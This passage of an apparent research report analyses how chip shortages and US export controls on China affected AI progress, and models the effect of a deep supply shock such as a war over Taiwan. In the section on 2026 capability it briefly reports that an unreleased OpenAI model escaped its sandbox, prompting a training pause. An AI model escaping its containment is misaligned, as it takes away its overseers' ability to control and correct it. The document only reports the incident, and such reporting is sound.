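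DeepSeek's low training cost also leaves out the experiments before the final run, which use most of a frontier developer's R&D compute. The cost figure therefore can't show how much research DeepSeek had to give up, or how good its models would have been with ten times the chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. To measure the gap, it finds the latest leading American model that the best Chinese model has matched and counts the time since the American model's release. Scores within one point count as equal.

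The next table applies the same method to selected Chinese record-holders, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data. It shows each model's lag on its release day, when the lag is shortest.

| Chinese model | Release | Index score | Latest American leader matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4 | 14.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 |
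| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro | 7.6 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |

The lag was longest at the start, when Chinese developers had just spent a year buying H800s freely. It then shrank, although the H20 was a much weaker chip. It rose to 7.6 months in January 2026, after the H20 ban, which would fit a delayed effect, but by July it was back to about five months. An error of two index points would change these figures by a month or two.

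Other measures give a wider range:

- **Near parity.** Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).
- **Four months.** Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.
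- **Eight months.** A US government evaluation in May 2026 reached this figure. One objection in the discussion thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* was that some of its tests were private, so nobody else could run them.

The eight-month figure seems to measure DeepSeek's lag, not that of China's best model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, matched GPT-5 on the index, which puts it 8.5 months behind.

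Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3 were more flattering. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that K3 beat Claude Fable 5, the index leader at the time, on 12 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion, so the controls had not confined Chinese developers to small models by 2026.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

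A lag alone is weak evidence that the controls had an effect, because Chinese developers were behind before the controls began. Huawei announced a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3. Parameter count is a poor measure of capability, but Epoch AI's index comparison starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so it can't be used to measure the earlier gap.

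Meta and Mistral, which started late but could buy chips freely, both took about 16 months to match GPT-4. Alibaba took 15 months to come within a point of it and 18 to pass it. On that evidence, the first year of controls delayed Alibaba by a couple of months at most, and possibly not at all.

The comparison with Mistral later turned in China's favour. The best Mistral model in Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 142.5 in April 2026 and was about 16 months behind the American frontier. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released the same month, scored 151.0. Mistral had legal access to every Nvidia chip, but much less money than Alibaba. Chips are evidently only one factor in how far a follower lags.

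The measured lag, which averages seven months, is also shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. In the model that gave a delay of about two months for the 2023–2024 shortage, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 23 months behind if compute grows 3.3-fold a year and 17 months behind if it grows fivefold. If followers can use the leaders' methods at once and differ only in training compute, those lags fall to 12 and nine months.

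Part of the difference may be that the strongest Chinese developers have more chips than MiniMax and Zhipu. Copying probably matters too, because Chinese developers can learn from experiments others have run by reading published methods, hiring researchers who know what worked, and training on the output of American models. The controls therefore show how scarcity affects followers, whereas leaders slowed by a shortage would have nobody to copy.

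### The shortage of 2026

The 2026 shortage began in the rental market. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. By then providers had no chips left to rent on demand, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, although Nvidia had since released the faster Blackwell generation.

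Demand was again the main cause of the shortage. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot does. OpenAI's usage grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. But supply problems made it worse. Contract prices for two common types of memory rose to four and five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Advanced logic wafers at TSMC were also in short supply, whereas in 2023 the company had spare wafer capacity.

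The size of the shortage is hard to estimate. If every 10% rise in rent cut demand by about 10%, the rise from $1.70 to $2.35 means renters went without 28% of the H100s they would have rented at the old price. If demand was half as sensitive to price, they went without 15%. That range overlaps the 15–23% shortfall in 2023, but it covers only part of the market, because the large AI developers get most of their chips under four- or five-year contracts. More expensive memory would also have raised rents even without extra demand.

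Sources disagree about when the shortage began. SemiAnalysis reports rising rents from January. The data company Ornn, whose index follows rental deals, recorded a fall of about 23% in H100 and Blackwell rents during the first quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Ornn's Blackwell price then rose steeply, and Tunguz (2026) reported a jump from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. Two reports of Ornn's figures that autumn give different rises in H100 rents since January, 54% in the Russian article and 35% in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, but in both, H200 rents had more than doubled.

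The shortage eased in November. Parekh writes that SpaceX, which rents out chips, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Brokers said some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Similar resale marked the end of the H100 queue in February 2024. The shortage therefore lasted about eight to ten months.

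### What developers gave up

As in 2023, developers said much more about lost products than about lost research. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in April that the company was passing up business because it lacked computing capacity, according to Exame's *OpenAI recusa projetos por falta de capacidade computacional em 2026* (2026). In a memo, OpenAI called compute "a product constraint", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, but it was also using the memo to present its building plans as better than Anthropic's.

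Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time, which means nearly eight hours of downtime a month. The usual industry standard of 99.99% allows about four minutes. Anthropic also limited its newest model to about 40 organisations that spring, but Tunguz attributes this to security as well as capacity.

OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video app, also has two explanations. The Decoder reports that the company wanted the chips for coding and business products. Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* says OpenAI closed it to save money, having missed its revenue targets and worried about paying for the computing power it had already ordered. Both could be true, but if OpenAI feared it had ordered too many chips, it was not simply short of them.

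The clearest case of lost research comes from Google. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the company cut the computing power of one of Noam Shazeer's teams in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Smaller developers had less room to adjust. Arcee, a start-up that builds open models, lost a deal for computing power when its partner's data centre ran late. None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a frontier training run because it couldn't get chips.

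### Capability in 2026

Frontier AI kept improving at about the same pace in the first half of 2026. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. It had risen at almost the same rate between the first reasoning models in September 2024 and December 2025.

No model beat the June record by 13 August, the last date in the data. By then the frontier was two points below the trend, equal to about 1.7 months of progress. That is close to the delay expected from a shortage like the one in 2023, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because records had lasted about seven weeks on average, this one had stood for only nine, and the score was still within the range that Epoch AI expects from normal variation.

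It is also too early to judge the effect. Chips take five to nine months to contribute to a released model, so chips missing between January and March would affect models released between June and December. The data end before most of that period.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for safety reasons during the 2026 shortage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. If scores from late 2026 fall below the trend, either the pauses or the shortage could be the reason. The pauses would also have freed chips, which may have helped ease the shortage.

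### Which case is better identified

The table compares the three cases by cause, depth, length, who was hit and outcome.

| | 2023–2024 shortage | Export controls on China | 2026 shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Surge in demand, limited packaging | US government decisions | Surge in demand, limited memory, wafers and data centres |
| Computing power missing | 15–23% | Little until October 2023, then up to two-thirds of legal purchases in 2024 | Perhaps 15–28% of one-year H100 rentals |
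| Length | About a year | Four years so far | About eight to ten months |
| Hit hardest | Buyers whom Nvidia didn't favour | All Chinese developers | Start-ups and others without long contracts |
| Measured outcome | One to twelve months behind trend, depending on the trend line | Three to eight months behind American models since mid-2024 | On trend until June 2026 |

In one respect, the export controls are the best natural experiment of the three. They were not a response to AI suddenly becoming more profitable, so they avoid the main difficulty with both shortages. A government set the dates, the rules specify the chips, and the companies covered are publicly known.

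It is hard to tell how much the limits reduced Chinese companies' access to chips, because the companies bought chips ahead of each ban and rented others abroad. They also received strong support from their government, partly in response to the controls. There are no comparable scores from before October 2022, so the estimate depends on comparing Chinese companies with a handful of other latecomers such as Meta and Mistral, which differ from Alibaba and DeepSeek in much more than their access to chips.

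The 2026 shortage is harder to interpret than the 2023–2024 one. It showed more clearly in prices, because chip rents rose with demand, whereas Nvidia held H100 prices nearly steady during the earlier shortage. But the safety pauses interrupted training at the largest developers just when any effect of the 2026 shortage should have appeared, and no such pause affected the early 2024 figures.

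## What can a short, partial shortage say about a deep one?

AI developers probably still ended each year with more computing power than they started with during the 2023–2024 shortage, under the export controls on China and in the 2026 shortage. None of these comes close to a deep shock, in which most new leading-edge chips stop arriving for a year or more. A year like that might set a leading developer back three to twelve months, compared with about two months for the 2023 shortfall. A second year might add another six to twelve months. These estimates extrapolate a simple model to conditions that nobody has observed. The 2023–2024 shortage is a better guide to who would get the remaining chips and how long the effect would take to appear in new models than to the size of the setback.

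### What a deep shock would look like

The usual example of a deep shortage is a war over Taiwan. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that AI depends on factories there, which Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. An invasion might also stop the factories without hitting them, because they need constant help from engineers, suppliers and software companies around the world, and many of those people would leave. Mark Liu, TSMC's former chairman, warned that an invasion would leave the factories "not operable", according to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*.

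Few other companies could take over the work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174. The paper also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92%, but that figure dates from 2021, before TSMC began volume production in Arizona.

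| | 2023–2024 shortage | Deep shock |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Deliveries grew, but more slowly than demand | Deliveries fall close to zero, and the stock of chips stops growing |
| Depth | Buyers lacked 15–23% of the computing power they wanted | A developer used to 3.3-fold yearly growth lacks 70% after one year and 91% after two |
| Length | About a year | A year or more, possibly several |
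| Breadth | Mainly one packaging step | Logic, memory and packaging together |
| Warning | Months of rising orders and public forecasts from TSMC | Possibly none |
| Expected recovery | 12 to 18 months, with new capacity already on order | Unknown, and several years if factories need rebuilding |

Advance warning of a shortage matters because buyers can stockpile. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls. Developers who expected a deep shortage would try to do the same, but they could only stockpile by taking chips or memory that others had already ordered.

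### Why the effect can't be scaled up

Multiplying the delay from the 2023 shortfall would not give a sound estimate of the damage from a deep shock, partly because compute grew quickly throughout 2023 and 2024. The stock of Nvidia chips nearly doubled in 2023, and OpenAI's computing power grew 3.7-fold in 2024. A year without growth is far outside that range.

The 2023 shortage also delayed chip deliveries rather than preventing them. Buyers were short by two to five months of Nvidia's output, and TSMC was expanding fast enough to make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

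A year's stoppage at the later rate would lose 780,000 to 900,000 wafers, more than the 580,000–625,000 that went into chips shipped in 2025. The restarted lines would have to fill both old and new orders, so unless TSMC resumed with much more capacity than before, the whole schedule of chip deliveries would slip by about a year.

Losing chip factories would be worse than losing chips, because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can turn out chips for many. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, give this reason for treating sales of AI chips more leniently than sales of the equipment that makes them. Factories can also take years to replace. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, and it could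 call on experienced engineers in Taiwan, which it might not be able to do after a war.

In 2023 a developer that couldn't buy H100s could rent them, move its own chips between projects or wait a few months. In a deep shortage, waiting would bring no new chips, and renting would only move existing chips between users, so a rich developer could gain but the field as a whole could not. OpenAI had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it doubled its share by renting or buying chips from weaker companies, it would gain the equivalent of seven months of compute growth at 3.3-fold a year. The best models might therefore keep improving for a while after most developers had stalled.

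### A year of slower growth and a year of none

The proportional-growth model, which Whitfill and colleagues built and which gave the two-month estimate for 2023, makes progress proportional to the growth of R&D compute. Suppose a developer's compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year. In a year like 2023 it ends up 20% short, so its compute grows 2.64-fold:

ln 2.64 / ln 3.3 = 0.97 / 1.19 = 81% of normal progress, or 2.2 months lost

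In a deep shock its compute doesn't grow at all:

ln 1 / ln 3.3 = 0 / 1.19 = 0% of normal progress, or 12 months lost

The shortfall at the end of the second year is 70%, 3.5 times the 20% in the first, but the delay is more than five times as long. Multiplying the 2023 delay by 3.5 would give 7.8 months, so scaling the delay in proportion to the shortfall gives too low an estimate even if the model is right.

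The model is least reliable when growth stops. Its long-run equation holds only after research has adjusted to a new pace, and Whitfill and colleagues note that the adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly. With no growth at all, it never finishes. Researchers still have all their old chips and go on finding better methods, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. With the same settings as in the earlier example of gradual adjustment (λ = 1 and λ/β = 0.95), the pace of efficiency gains after t years is this fraction of the old one:

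1 / (1 + 1.19 × t)

The pace falls to 46% after one year and 30% after two. Over the first year, efficiency still improves 2.1-fold, instead of the usual 3.1-fold. In a more optimistic version, new ideas don't get harder to find, so efficiency keeps improving at its old pace and the developer loses only the growth of its training runs.

| Assumption about algorithmic efficiency | Months lost in a year of 2.64-fold growth | Months lost in a year of no growth | Months lost in two years of no growth |
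|---|---|---|---|
| Follows compute growth at once | 2.2 | 12 | 24 |
| Slows gradually | 1.6 | 8.2 | 18 |
| Keeps its old pace | 1.2 | 6.2 | 12.3 |

Several other assumptions also break down in a deep shock.

The model holds the split of compute between training and experiments constant, but developers could change it. If a developer's largest run took a tenth of its R&D compute, it could raise that share to three-tenths by using more chips or training for longer. Epoch AI expects runs of up to nine months if hardware and software progress stalls, compared with about 100 days for GPT-4. The larger share would triple the size of the largest run and cut the compute for experiments by 22%. In the gradual version, that would reduce the first year's loss from 8.2 months to about three. But a developer can do this only once, and the total loss after two years would still be 13 months. The developer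 would also have compute for only about two experiments the size of the final run, instead of nine, which could slow research more than the calculation allows for.

If chips wore out faster than new ones arrived, compute would shrink. The long-run equation would then predict that time horizons shrink too, even though developers would keep their existing methods and models.

Leaving out the research that AI systems do themselves was harmless for 2023 but is riskier now. Whitfill and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the relationship they found between compute and time horizon in 2019–2025 will hold after that.

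The model has been applied to a long slowdown, though not to a complete stop. OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, an AI system that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A deep shortage would work the same way. Models already in training when the factories stopped would come out on time, while those that depended on the missing chips could be late by the whole length of the stoppage or more.

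### Which losses would bite first

AI chips use very different shares of the world supply of their three main components. Epoch AI estimated how much of the 2025 supply of each went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. The last column of the table shows how much of their supply these companies would lose if world output fell by 30% and they outbid every other customer for the rest.

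| Component | Four designers' share in 2025 | Time from this step to shipment | Designers' loss if output fell 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90%, or 80–85% by a second estimate | About 8 weeks | 13–22% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | At least 8 weeks | At least 22% |
| Advanced logic (3–5 nanometres) | 11–12% | About 16 weeks | None |

The second packaging estimate comes from the explorer that Epoch AI launched in May 2026. It covers the period after TSMC had expanded its lines. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, according to its *AI Chip Components*, and the annual figures roughly agree with those of several outside analysts. The real share going to AI is higher, because the estimates leave out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and others.

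Packaging would limit supply first. If TSMC's packaging lines stopped, finished AI chips would run out after about eight weeks, even if its wafer factories kept working. But the main bottleneck has changed before, from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025, as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

A loss of memory would hurt almost as quickly, although designers could soften it by going back to chips with less memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Designers could build more of the lower-memory chips from the same memory supply, though each would run large models less well. They would also save money, since memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025.

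Logic is the component with the most slack, because most advanced wafers go into phones, personal computers and network equipment, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those products. In principle, AI chip production would suffer only after the world had lost about 88% of its advanced logic supply. A shutdown in Taiwan could cause a loss that large. If Taiwan still made 92% of leading-edge logic, the remaining 8% would cover at most two-thirds of what the four designers used in 2025. Some of it would come from Samsung and Intel, whose processes differ from TSMC's, so the designers would have to adapt their chips first. The slack is also shrinking, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process and AI will take a growing share of advanced wafers.

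The 2023–2024 shortage is weak evidence about the effects of a shutdown in Taiwan. TSMC had spare wafer capacity in 2023, so the shortage barely affected the supply of logic wafers, and nobody saw what happens when AI companies have to compete for them.

### Lessons that carry over

Sellers would probably ration chips again and serve start-ups last, as they did in 2023 and 2026. In a deep shortage, governments would probably also influence who got chips, especially if the remaining ones had military uses.

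In a deep shock, developers would probably again try to protect their largest training runs and their paying customers. The pressure this time would come from growing usage, since developers would keep the chips they already had. Suppose a developer uses half its chips to serve customers, and demand rises by half over the year. Without more efficient models, serving would take three-quarters of the chips, and R&D would lose half its compute. The developer would have to choose between raising prices, turning customers away and slowing its research.

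A deep shortage would also take about as long as the partial one to affect models, or longer. Chips still in production when packaging stopped would add eight weeks to the earlier lag of five to nine months, for a total of about seven to eleven months. A year-long stoppage could be almost over before the first weaker or later model appeared. Lead times are growing as projects get bigger, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so the lag could be longer for the models of the late 2020s.

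Installed chips would greatly soften a deep shortage at first. If the world's stock of computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year, more than half of it is less than a year old, and only about 8% is more than three years old. Few chips would therefore wear out during a year without deliveries. An analyst quoted in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) also says that older chips stay useful for longer than many investors feared. But after three years without deliveries, every chip would be at least three years old, and the stock could start to shrink quickly.

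### A long pause or continued software progress

People who expect a deep shock to act as a long pause think that better algorithms depend on growing compute. The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. If most progress in algorithms works this way, a freeze in compute would stop the gains from old ideas as well as slow the search for new ones.

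That argument is weaker than it looks for a developer that already uses transformers. Its methods would be as efficient after the shock as before, and it would lose only the extra advantage over LSTMs, which nobody trains any more. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the measured pace of progress depends on the starting algorithm, and can look exponential against one baseline and zero against another.

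On the other side, Sanderson and colleagues concluded that language models would keep improving, though more slowly, if computing power froze at its current level. They point to methods that help at any scale, such as rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words, and FlashAttention, which does the same calculations while moving less data. They measured a gain of up to 3.5-fold from such methods, equal to about six and a half months of normal progress for a developer whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year. But researchers took years to find these methods, and frontier developers already use most of them.

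Sanderson and colleagues also found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute. They estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts designs by a factor of about seven. A frontier developer would still have both in a deep shortage, but it might miss the next invention that pays off only in larger runs.

Barnett is more optimistic about research on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks rival states probably already have enough hardware to keep inventing methods at the current pace, and that researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer. A frontier developer in a deep shortage would have far more hardware than those states. However, his data come from a period when the leading developers had plenty of compute.

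The two sides disagree mainly about how fast research slows when the compute for experiments stops growing. The model's most pessimistic and most optimistic assumptions lead to results about six months of progress apart in a year without new chips, but only one month apart in a year like 2023. Test scores can't reliably reveal a delay shorter than about five months, so even perfect records of the 2023–2024 shortage could not show which side is right.
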